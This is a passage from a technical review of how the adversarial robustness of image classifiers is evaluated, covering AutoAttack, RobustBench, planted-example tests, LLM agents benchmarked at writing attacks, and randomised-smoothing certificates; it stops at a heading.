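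Pintor and colleagues tested the indicators on defences with known flaws, using 100 images for each. Every flawed test triggered at least one indicator, while sound tests of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one triggered none. The remedies reduced the accuracy of defensive distillation from 95% to 1%, and that of ensemble diversity from 48% to 0%. The accuracy of k-winners-take-all fell from 67% to 9%, but two indicators were still triggered. This was correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its accuracy below 1% with ten times as many random samples.

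Six more recent models, all with published claims of robustness, triggered the last indicator on at least two of the ten images checked. Pintor and colleagues called those tests unreliable but did not produce stronger attacks to show that the models' accuracy was lower. The remedies for the last two indicators still require someone to design a better loss. Even if no indicator is triggered, a better attack may exist, just as software that passes its tests may still have bugs.

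### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack fails, testers usually can't tell whether it missed something. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, got around this by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists. For each test image, their procedure works as follows:

1. Draw random altered images, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
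2. Run them through the defended network, leaving out its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer that gives the inner images one label and the edge images another. Skip the test image if the layer can't separate them perfectly.
4. Run the designers' attack on the modified network, starting from the original image.

Every edge image is now an adversarial example within the budget. If an attack can't find one here, its failure on the real defence isn't evidence that the defence works. Zimmermann and colleagues required a success rate of at least 95%. They also ran a purely random search with about as many tries, because the test is too easy to be informative if random guessing can pass it.

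A detector needs two versions of the test. In the first, the attack has to find a planted example that escapes the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version if the detector rarely flags anything, so in the second, the attack has to find a planted example that the detector catches.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to thirteen defences, only some of them from Tramèr and colleagues' list. The original attacks failed the test for eleven. Other researchers had already broken nine of those, and the test led to the defeat of the remaining two. For the first of these two, the original attack found a planted example only 4% of the time, because the designers' code let some of the network's internal statistics shift during the attack. Fixing the bug and using more steps raised the success rate to 100% and lowered the defence's accuracy from 60.15% to at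 most 1%. The second was a detector, which its designers had tested with an attack that did not take the detector into account. A better attack lowered its accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two flawed attacks. EMPIR's designers had a working attack but aimed it away from the network's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test didn't reveal this error because the modified network labels every original image correctly. For the other defence, the modified network was too easy to fool, and random search succeeded on more than 75% of images.

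Some attacks also failed the test even though they had broken the real defence. A poor score is therefore a reason to doubt the attack, but it doesn't establish whether the defence is robust. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a poor score to a mistake in a proof, which doesn't settle whether the theorem is true. They think a poor score should be enough to reject a claim of robustness, even if nobody has produced adversarial examples against the defence.

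### Language models as attackers

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* states that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That is fair if automation means a fixed program that runs the same attacks on every defence. A language model that can read a defence's code and write an attack for it is a different kind of automation, and Carlini, Rando, Tramèr and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark, *AutoAdvExBench*, to test how well it works.

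They began with 612,495 research papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of the code would not run even after hours of work, often because it depended on outdated software. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. For comparison, they added 24 defences from a self-study course, whose teachers had rewritten published defences to be short and clear.

The language model gets the code, 1,000 images and a budget, and must return altered images. An attack counts as a success if it reduces accuracy to less than half of what it is on the unaltered images. The model works as an agent, so it can run code, look at the results and try again. It has to complete four steps: run the defence, make it differentiable, try the fast gradient sign method, and extend that method to many iterations. The table shows for how many of the 51 research defences each model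 completed each step.

| Model | Runs | Differentiable | One-step attack | Many-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21% of the research defences and 13 of the 24 course exercises. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but far fewer research defences (the paper gives both 6 and 9). A benchmark made only of tidy exercises would have ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher, even though it did worse on real research code.

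Many failures had little to do with adversarial examples. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version lacked. Other failures came from misleading gradients. In one case, the agent kept a step that had no gradient and made one up for it, but the made-up gradient returned the sum of the input pixels and was useless for an attack. When the many-step attack stalled on obfuscated gradients, the best agent never found the right fix. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence did not help much.

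Carlini and colleagues caution that a success on the benchmark does not prove that a defence is broken, because they may have simplified the defence or chosen poor settings for it. Each attempt cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so agents could be useful for a first check even with a low success rate. The scores come from models available by March 2025, and newer ones could do considerably better because language models have since become much better at writing code.

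## AutoAttack and RobustBench: robustness measured by a standard set of attacks

Adapting an attack to each defence takes time and skill, and the results are hard to compare because each defence is tested with a different attack. A common test would run the same attacks on every model at the same budget. This only helps if the attacks work on nearly every model without adjustment, and researchers tried several kinds of shared test before one came close to doing so.

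### Public targets and contests

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues released their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and challenged others to break them. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues write in *RobustBench* (2020) that researchers came to test every new L∞ attack on those networks and on a pair from a later method, TRADES. Croce and colleagues thought two models per dataset were too few, and suspected that after so many attempts some attacks had become fitted to those particular models.

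In 2017, the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) hosted a competition in which teams entered attacks and defences, and the organisers ran them against each other. Because the competition had a deadline, it could only find the best defence against the attacks entered by then. The runner-up defence relied partly on random resizing, which Athalye and colleagues broke a few months later.

Other projects ran many attacks on many defences. One of them, DEEPSEC, averaged its results over the attacks, which hides the worst case. If three attacks leave a model with 90%, 80% and 10% accuracy, the average is 60%, but robust accuracy is at most 10%. In 2019, Dong and colleagues argued that measuring accuracy at a single size of allowed change gave too little information, so they plotted accuracy against a range of sizes, in what they called robustness curves. However, Croce and colleagues note that this study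 left out some of the best defences and attacks, and that a few of its scores were higher than those in the original papers, a sign of weaker attacks. The website RobustML collected claims of robustness and invited outsiders to refute them, but too few did.

Governments also took up testing by attack. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), which funded new defences and shared software for attacking them. In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy that standardises the names of attacks on AI systems and defences against them.

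### A version of PGD that sets its own step size

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack, which has no settings for the user to choose. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which changes how PGD chooses its step size. Ordinary PGD changes each pixel by a fixed amount at each step, and an amount that suits one model may not suit another. Suppose the loss is highest when a pixel's total change is 0.03 and falls off evenly on both sides. With steps of 0.08, the total change alternates between 0 and 0.08. Auto-PGD halves the step and restarts from the better of the two points, which brings the change to 0.04. Two more halvings bring it to 0.03.

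Auto-PGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget and decides as it goes when to halve them. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss.
- The highest loss so far has not improved since the last check, and the attack did not halve the step size then.

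After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best image found so far. With a budget of 8/255, the first steps are 16/255, and they shrink to 8/255 if 16 or fewer of the first 22 raise the loss. The large early steps explore the whole allowed region, and the small later ones refine the best result. Each step also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which smooths the path.

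Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With cross-entropy as the loss, the version of PGD that was most often the strongest reduced the models' average accuracy to 54.84%, and Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.00%. Replacing cross-entropy with a new loss lowered Auto-PGD's average much further, to 48.53%.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Multiplying all of a network's raw scores by the same number never changes its labels, but it can make the slopes of cross-entropy vanish. Defensive distillation had done this by accident. Carlini and Wagner's margin loss avoids the problem in most cases, though it still grows with the scores. Croce and Hein divided the margin by another difference between scores, so that any common factor cancels out. They call the result the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss:

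DLR loss = −(score of the correct class − highest other score) ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)

The next table shows what happens to three scores, with the correct class first, when a network multiplies them by 10 and by 100.

| Raw scores | Slope of cross-entropy for the second score | Margin loss | DLR loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.117 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 40, 20, 0 | 0.000000002 | −20 | −0.5 |
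| 400, 200, 0 | 0 | −200 | −0.5 |

The slope of cross-entropy for a wrong class equals the probability of that class. In the last row, this probability is so small that the computer rounds it to zero. An L∞ attack uses only the sign of each slope, so it can follow a very small slope but not a slope of zero, which has no sign.

The denominator uses the third-highest score because dividing by the gap between the highest and second-highest scores would always give −1 when the prediction is correct, leaving the attack nothing to improve. With the third-highest score, the loss runs from −1 to 0 while the prediction is correct and becomes positive once it is wrong.

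The effect appears in a CIFAR-10 network trained by Atzmon and colleagues. Its accuracy was 81.30% on clean images, 79.67% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss, and 41.16% under Auto-PGD with DLR loss. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy also became effective when Croce and Hein divided the network's raw scores by a constant. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they were not misled, but a tester who relied on cross-entropy would have reported nearly double the network's robust accuracy.

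AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims at one wrong class at a time:

targeted DLR loss = −(score of the correct class − score of the target) ÷ (highest score − average of the third- and fourth-highest scores)

The denominator uses an average because the target class may have the third-highest score, in which case the original denominator would again make the loss constant. The attack tries the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image, which on CIFAR-10 are all the wrong classes. Targeting takes more computation but finds more adversarial examples. The targeted attack did better in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet models, once by more than 12 percentage points.

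### A boundary search and a search without gradients

The other two attacks work differently from PGD, so that they can succeed where it fails. FAB looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary between the correct class and a target class. Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary as flat near the current image and recomputes it after each move. If the smallest change it finds is within the budget, the attack succeeds. The original version of FAB considered the boundaries with all the other classes at every step, which takes too much computation and memory for ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack therefore gives FAB nine target classes as well.

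Square Attack needs no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels, runs the model to get its scores, and keeps the change if it brings the image closer to being misclassified. It repeats this up to 5,000 times.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, FAB, and Square Attack. Each later attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

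### The re-test of more than 50 models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers, using the same settings for all of them. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the published figure. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the other model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the published one, but the model's designers had used an attack that required much more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

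The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that each attack left on six of the models.

| Model | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.6 | 90.6 | 93.7 | 88.6 | 88.5 | 89.6 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
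| Adversarial interpolation, CIFAR-10 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 | 15.5 |

Three of the attacks each failed badly on at least one model. FAB found no adversarial examples on k-winners-take-all, because the model's jagged loss gives it no usable boundary to follow, while Square Attack did best there. The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable across all the models tested. Model accuracy under this attack was never more than 12 points above accuracy under the best single attack, whereas the gap reached 89 points for cross-entropy, 59 for FAB and 70 for Square Attack.

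Square Attack was also the strongest attack on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. That fits the filters the network had learned, which set dark pixels to zero and so remove their gradients. Their CIFAR-10 network lost little accuracy under AutoAttack. It scored 44.0%, less than two points below the 45.8% they had measured with their strongest attack. The published figure in the table is slightly higher than 45.8%. Several newer defences that claimed record robustness scored well below this network.

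Certified models allow a rough check on how many adversarial examples AutoAttack misses. One certified MNIST network kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack, and a proof guaranteed at least 93.32%, so the attacks missed adversarial examples on at most 0.64% of the images. However, the designers had trained that network to be easy to analyse, so the result may not carry over to networks without a proof.

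For models with random components, Croce and Hein averaged each gradient over 20 runs. They left out FAB because its examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness makes them fail. In all nine tests, accuracy under this version of AutoAttack was lower than the models' designers had published, and for one model it was 9.9% instead of 47.6%.

Croce and Hein did not present AutoAttack as the strongest possible attack. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence.

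### Which models RobustBench accepts

Later in 2020, Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack as the basis of RobustBench, an ongoing public ranking of robust models. The maintainers run AutoAttack on each model themselves. If someone else obtains a lower robust accuracy with a different attack, they publish that figure too, in a column headed "best known robust accuracy". When AutoAttack flags its own result as possibly unreliable, the maintainers try an adaptive attack.

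RobustBench accepts a model only if it meets three conditions, each aimed at a type of defence that had defeated standard attacks without becoming more robust:

- The gradients with respect to the image must not be zero in general. This excludes defences that round the pixels, such as thermometer encoding. BPDA can break these, but a person has to choose a suitable approximation for each one.
- The same image must always produce the same output. This excludes random resizing. Averaging the gradients over many runs often works against such defences, but not always. Robust accuracy also means something different when a model can label the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.
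- The model must not run an optimisation while it classifies. This excludes Defense-GAN, which searches for a matching generated picture every time. Computing gradients through such a search is difficult or extremely expensive.

RobustBench accepts models with a mathematical guarantee of robustness. Its CIFAR-10 ranking includes one with 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and a proven accuracy of 32.24%.

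Croce and colleagues concede that the rules may bias the ranking, since a defence could break all three and still be robust, yet RobustBench would exclude it. They preferred a reliable ranking of some defences to one open to all defences but with inflated scores, and said they would relax the rules if someone found a standard attack that works on the excluded types. Habibi and colleagues say the 76.63% score of their oscillator network is not directly comparable with RobustBench scores, because the network starts from random states and so falls outside the rules.

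### The leading scores in 2026

In April 2026, the largest network from Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The best robust accuracy from October 2020 was 65.87%, so the record rose by about eight points in under four years. The list has no entries from after 2024.

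Some papers give a higher record. *VanillaBench* and Habibi et al. both name a network that scored 75.28% as the most robust, but that score is from AutoAttack alone. An adapted attack reduced this to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the network second.

On ImageNet, RobustBench uses a smaller budget of 4/255, so its scores cannot be compared with those for CIFAR-10. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust classifiers. The strongest was Swin-L, a large transformer network on the ImageNet ranking, with 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. These figures come from a random sample of 1,000 images, so the robust accuracy has a margin of error of about three points either way.

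### Gains that disappear under an adapted attack

The network that scores 75.28% is Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a component called MeanSparse added after training. MeanSparse removes small deviations of the network's internal values from their average. The gradient is zero wherever it removes a deviation, so standard gradient attacks lose some of the information they use to choose a direction. BPDA restores this information by ignoring the removal step on the backward pass.

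RobustBench lists two more networks with MeanSparse and another with a stable neural ODE, a block that pulls slightly different inputs towards the same internal state. The ranking also includes each network's score without the addition. The table compares these scores, with the CIFAR-100 figures taken from RobustBench's ranking for that dataset.

| Addition | Images | Network without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
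|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Stable neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

All four additions appear to help under AutoAttack, but all four scores drop below the original network's when the attack is adapted. For the neural ODE, the adapted attack simply transferred adversarial examples made on the original network. The scores are upper bounds on robustness, so they do not prove that the additions do harm, but they leave no evidence of a benefit. The apparent gains of one to five points are about as large as the gaps between the leading entries.

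RobustBench flagged the AutoAttack result for the neural ODE as potentially unreliable, but not the results for MeanSparse. A model can therefore satisfy the admission rules, raise no flag, and still get too high a score. The score for k-winners-take-all, also on the list, fell from 18.50% under AutoAttack to 7.40% with more runs of Square Attack.

A defence that breaks the rules can mislead AutoAttack much more. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposed a classifier that looks at several versions of each image at once and reported high scores under AutoAttack. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), by Zhang and colleagues, breaks the design down into three parts:

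1. The classifier makes copies of the image at several resolutions. It shrinks each copy, adds random noise, enlarges it to the original size and adds noise again. It also applies random shifts and changes of contrast and colour. It then stacks the copies into a single input.
2. It reads off a prediction at several depths inside the network, as well as at the end.
3. It combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to be harder to manipulate than a simple average.

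The idea behind the defense is reasonable, because shrinking a picture from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 merges each block of 16 pixels into one, which mostly cancels out a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel. An attacker has to find a change that works at every resolution and at several depths of the network.

But the same features obstruct an attack that follows gradients. The noise makes each gradient differ from the last, and the combining rule can switch between predictions after a tiny change to the image. Zhang and colleagues found severe gradient masking in the defence. When they used known techniques to adapt the attack to it, most of the robustness that AutoAttack had measured disappeared. The random noise alone would have made the defence ineligible for RobustBench. An AutoAttack score for such a model falls outside the conditions under which Croce and colleagues consider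 the test reliable.

### What one number at one budget hides

Even an accurate score describes a model at only one perturbation budget, and changing the budget can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose two models are tested on the same ten images. Model A classifies seven of them correctly until the perturbation reaches 9/255, and the other three until it reaches 2/255. Model B classifies six correctly until the perturbation reaches 16/255, and the other four until it reaches 2/255. At the usual budget of 8/255, model A scores 70% and model B scores 60%. At 12/255, model A scores 0% and model B still scores 60%.

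Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found such reversals to be common. When they moved the budget away from RobustBench's value, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the L2 ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models they ranked under L∞ shifted by at least two places.

They propose drawing the whole robustness curve, as Dong and colleagues did, but with attacks that look for the smallest harmful change. They chose these attacks because the distances they find are enough to draw the curve at every budget. The area under the curve is the average distance, 6.9/255 for model A and 10.4/255 for model B.

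Scionis and colleagues also object that AutoAttack gives no indication of how much it missed and offers no way to spend more or less computation. *AutoAttack's* four attacks were chosen by hand, and *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) had already described a program that assembles a set from similar components. Scionis and colleagues build theirs as follows:

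1. Run a large pool of attacks on a set of models and record the smallest change that any attack finds for each image. They call the resulting curve the attack frontier.
2. Score a set of attacks by how close its own curve comes to the frontier, using a measure from an earlier benchmark, AttackBench.
3. Start with no attacks. Repeatedly give more computation to whichever attack brings the largest improvement for each extra query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model.
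4. Stop when the total number of queries reaches a limit.

They tested the resulting sets on 13 defences not used to build them. Under L2, a set with 4,000 queries per image matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, although AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. Under L∞, the norm that most rankings use, their sets matched or beat it on at most ten. Under L1, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, the number rose from eight with 4,000 queries to all 13 with 12,000.

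However, the frontier is only as reliable as the pool of attacks used to build it. If a defence causes every attack in the pool to miss adversarial examples, the sets built from the pool will look nearly perfect, but the defence will still score too high. The method measures how much a tester loses by running fewer of the pool's attacks, and it cannot detect an adversarial example that the whole pool misses.

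Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a single budget. They take the best accuracy that any model achieves at each size of change, and measure how far each defence falls short of it over the whole range. This avoids the arbitrary choice of 8/255, but the ranking still depends on another arbitrary choice, which is what sizes to include and how to weight them. Large changes may alter what a picture shows, and Bartoldson and colleagues had found examples of this even at 8/255.

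A score also covers only one norm. *Auto-ART* (2026) therefore tests ten models from the CIFAR-10 ranking under L∞, L2 and L1, at four or five budgets per norm, to look for weaknesses that the usual test would miss.

Finally, robust accuracy doesn't show how much accuracy a model loses on ordinary images. RobustBench lists clean accuracy beside it, but most of its entries are robust models, so readers have few ordinary models to compare them with. *VanillaBench* reports that the ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% clean accuracy, 13 points below the best ordinary classifier. Part of that gap comes from differences in design and training data. Across all 30 robust ImageNet models, the average gap is 17.9 points against the best ordinary classifier, but 8.5 points against ordinary networks of the same architecture.

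## Randomised smoothing: a guarantee that needs no attack

A robustness score measured with an attack holds only until someone finds a better attack. In 2017, Wong and Kolter cited defensive distillation and the claim that moving cameras make adversarial signs harmless, which both seemed sound until new attacks refuted them. They wanted a guarantee that would hold even if the attacker knew everything about the network. A proof can provide this because it covers every change within the budget, including changes that no known attack would find.

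### Proofs about the network itself

Exact verification treats the network as a set of equations. Most units in these networks are ReLUs, which pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so each unit is linear on either side of zero. The solver in *Reluplex* (2017) extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear problems. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that this solver lets a unit's input and output break the ReLU rule, repairs them later, and splits a unit into its two linear cases only when necessary. In the worst case, n units still give 2ⁿ combinations. *Reluplex* tested the solver on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and found that it could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could.

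Other methods save computation by passing bounds through the network layer by layer, but the bounds become loose. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, two units each copy it, and a third subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2 because it ignores the fact that the copies are equal. Over many layers, this excess width can grow until the bounds no longer rule out any label. Training a network to keep its bounds tight helps, but it limits what the network can learn. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that no method based on bounds had worked on a network large enough for ImageNet.

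### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues avoided the problem by proving something about a different classifier, which they built from the network. They call the network the base classifier, f. The smoothed classifier, g, adds random noise to the image many times and takes a vote:

g(x) = the class that f gives most often to x + noise

The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of σ for every pixel value. To certify an image, a computer does the following:

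1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound, p, on the class's true share of the vote. The chance that p is too high is at most 0.1%.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and a guaranteed L2 radius. Otherwise, abstain.

The radius is:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and the radius is 1.16. A lower bound of 0.9 would give 0.64, and 0.999 would give 1.55. (The general formula is half of σ times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's. The version above assumes that all the other votes go to a single rival.)

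An L2 change of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 brightness levels or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. Noise with σ = 0.5 on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has an L2 size of about 194, more than 160 times the radius in the example.

### Why the vote share fixes a radius

We know only that f assigns class A to at least 99% of the noisy copies of x. For any change δ, we want to find the smallest share of noisy copies of x + δ that f could label A.

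The two sets of noisy copies form clouds of the same shape, one shifted from the other by δ. The worst possible f would put its 1% of other labels on the images furthest along the direction of δ, because these are much more likely to come from the shifted cloud than from the original one. Cohen and colleagues proved this with an argument similar to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a statistical result on the best way to tell two distributions apart. The worst possible f is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ.

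In the example, that boundary lies 2.326 standard deviations from x, a distance of 1.16. Moving the image by δ brings it closer to the boundary, and class A's share of the vote falls to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

For a change of size 0.8, A's worst-case share of the votes is Φ(0.726), or about 77%, so A still wins. That share falls to 50% when the change reaches 1.16. In any real network, A's share is at least as large as in this worst case.

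No one can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone, because the worst-case f gives the same vote share and changes its label just beyond this radius. When f is linear, the certificate gives the exact distance to the boundary. For example, the four-pixel classifier from the first section has a score of 1.0. Noise with σ = 0.5 changes that score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 × √18, or 2.12, so about 68% of noisy copies get the label A. The formula turns this share into a radius of 0.24, the same distance as before.

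Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed smoothing and used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier. Their guarantee came from differential privacy, a theory of protecting personal data with noise, and gave much smaller radii.

### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The proof holds for any f, so f can be a network of any size. But f has to classify very noisy images correctly, which ordinary networks can't do, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, which meant the classifier didn't have to be retrained.

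Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced that denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise. They combined it with a classifier that was 88.6% accurate on clean images, and trained neither model further. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, the share of test images with a correct label and a guaranteed radius at least as large as the one stated. Each figure uses the best of three noise levels for that radius.

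| L2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Best earlier method | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| 1.5 | 29% | 39.8% | 38.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 30.4% | 29.5% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 23.4% | 13.1% |

Carlini and colleagues claim the best results up to a radius of 2, but an earlier method is slightly ahead in their table at 1.5 and 2.0. The gain at small radii is large, and clean accuracy also improved, to 82.8% at the lowest noise level compared with 67% for Cohen and colleagues.

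A diffusion model normally removes noise in many small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step because repeated steps produced sharper images with details that weren't in the original, and the classifier labelled those images correctly less often. With very heavy noise, the model can generate an object of the wrong class, and they think this explains the poor result at a radius of 3.

Earlier attacks had defeated a denoiser used on its own as a defence. In smoothing, an attacker may still fool the denoiser on many noisy copies, but the guarantee already allows for the worst possible change in the votes.

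### Networks that limit how fast a score can change

The main alternative to smoothing uses the Lipschitz constant, K, which limits how fast a network's score can change. If K is 2, a change of size 0.1 moves the score by at most 0.2, and an image with a score of 1.0 is safe from every change smaller than 0.5. This guarantee requires no sampling, so it has no chance of statistical error.

The usual way to bound K is to multiply all the layers' limits, but the result can be far larger than the true value. Ten layers that can each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if no change ever grows that much. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so each layer's limit is exactly 1. Keeping the matrices orthogonal during training takes a lot of computation, and most earlier networks of this kind had no more than 32 million parameters.

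In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) found a faster way to update orthogonal matrices and trained networks with one to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, they report up to 8% higher certified accuracy than earlier Lipschitz networks at an L2 radius of 1, and their results were still improving as the networks grew.

Smoothing has also become faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise spreads through a linear approximation of the network. It reports that certification is nearly ten times as fast as with standard smoothing, and that certified accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

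### The price of the guarantee

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a graphics processor, so they tested only 500. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify all 50,000 validation images at over 1,500 processor-hours, and trains a second network to predict the votes instead. Labelling an image without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, although the classifier abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also force it to abstain by bringing the vote close to a tie, even within the certified radius.

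The number of copies also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. A million copies would raise the radius only to about 4.35σ. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. Clean accuracy fell from 67% to 44% as Cohen and colleagues raised σ from 0.25 to 1.0.

The method also has a small chance of issuing a false certificate. A 0.1% chance per image would allow up to 50 false certificates on average across the full validation set.

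The guarantee is weak for L∞, the norm that most rankings use. Changing each of d pixel values by ε produces an L2 change of ε√d. An L2 radius of 1.0 on a 224 by 224 colour image therefore guarantees safety only from L∞ changes of up to 0.66/255. Covering the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 would require an L2 radius of about 6.1, but the limit is 3.8 for σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies. State-of-the-art L∞ results for smoothing nevertheless use this conversion, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026).

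### Certificates for wrong labels

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same near an image, but not that the label is right. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) exploited this with the Shadow Attack, which does not limit the norm of the change. The attack minimises the loss for a wrong class, averaged over noisy copies of the image, plus three penalties that keep the change looking natural. One limits the overall shift in colour, another keeps the change smooth from pixel to pixel, and the third makes it similar in the red, green and blue channels. The change is often a soft pattern of light and dark that is large in L2 norm but easy to overlook.

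The attack averages over noisy copies of the image, so it moves the image deep into the wrong class, where the vote is nearly unanimous. One altered photograph of a black swan was labelled "hook" with a large certified radius. The version of the attack that allowed small colour differences succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier had not abstained.

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger certified radii on average than natural ones. Their table supports this for CIFAR-10, where the average at σ = 0.5 rose from 0.47 to 0.65. On ImageNet, the claim holds only at σ = 0.25, and barely (0.31 compared with 0.30). At σ = 0.5, the altered images averaged 0.38 and the natural ones 0.61. The attack tried only ten wrong classes per ImageNet image, which may have weakened the attack.

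They also attacked CROWN-IBP, a defence that propagates bounds through the network. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, the defence certified a wrong label for about 33% of altered images and a correct label for about 28% of natural images.

All of these certificates are true. The altered image lies outside the region certified around the original, and its own certificate is correct about the region around it. The attack shows only that a certificate does not guarantee a correct label or an untampered image. Certificates can even help an attacker, because they give a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) describes an attack that uses them to reduce the median size of the change by more than 10%.

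### Rounding errors

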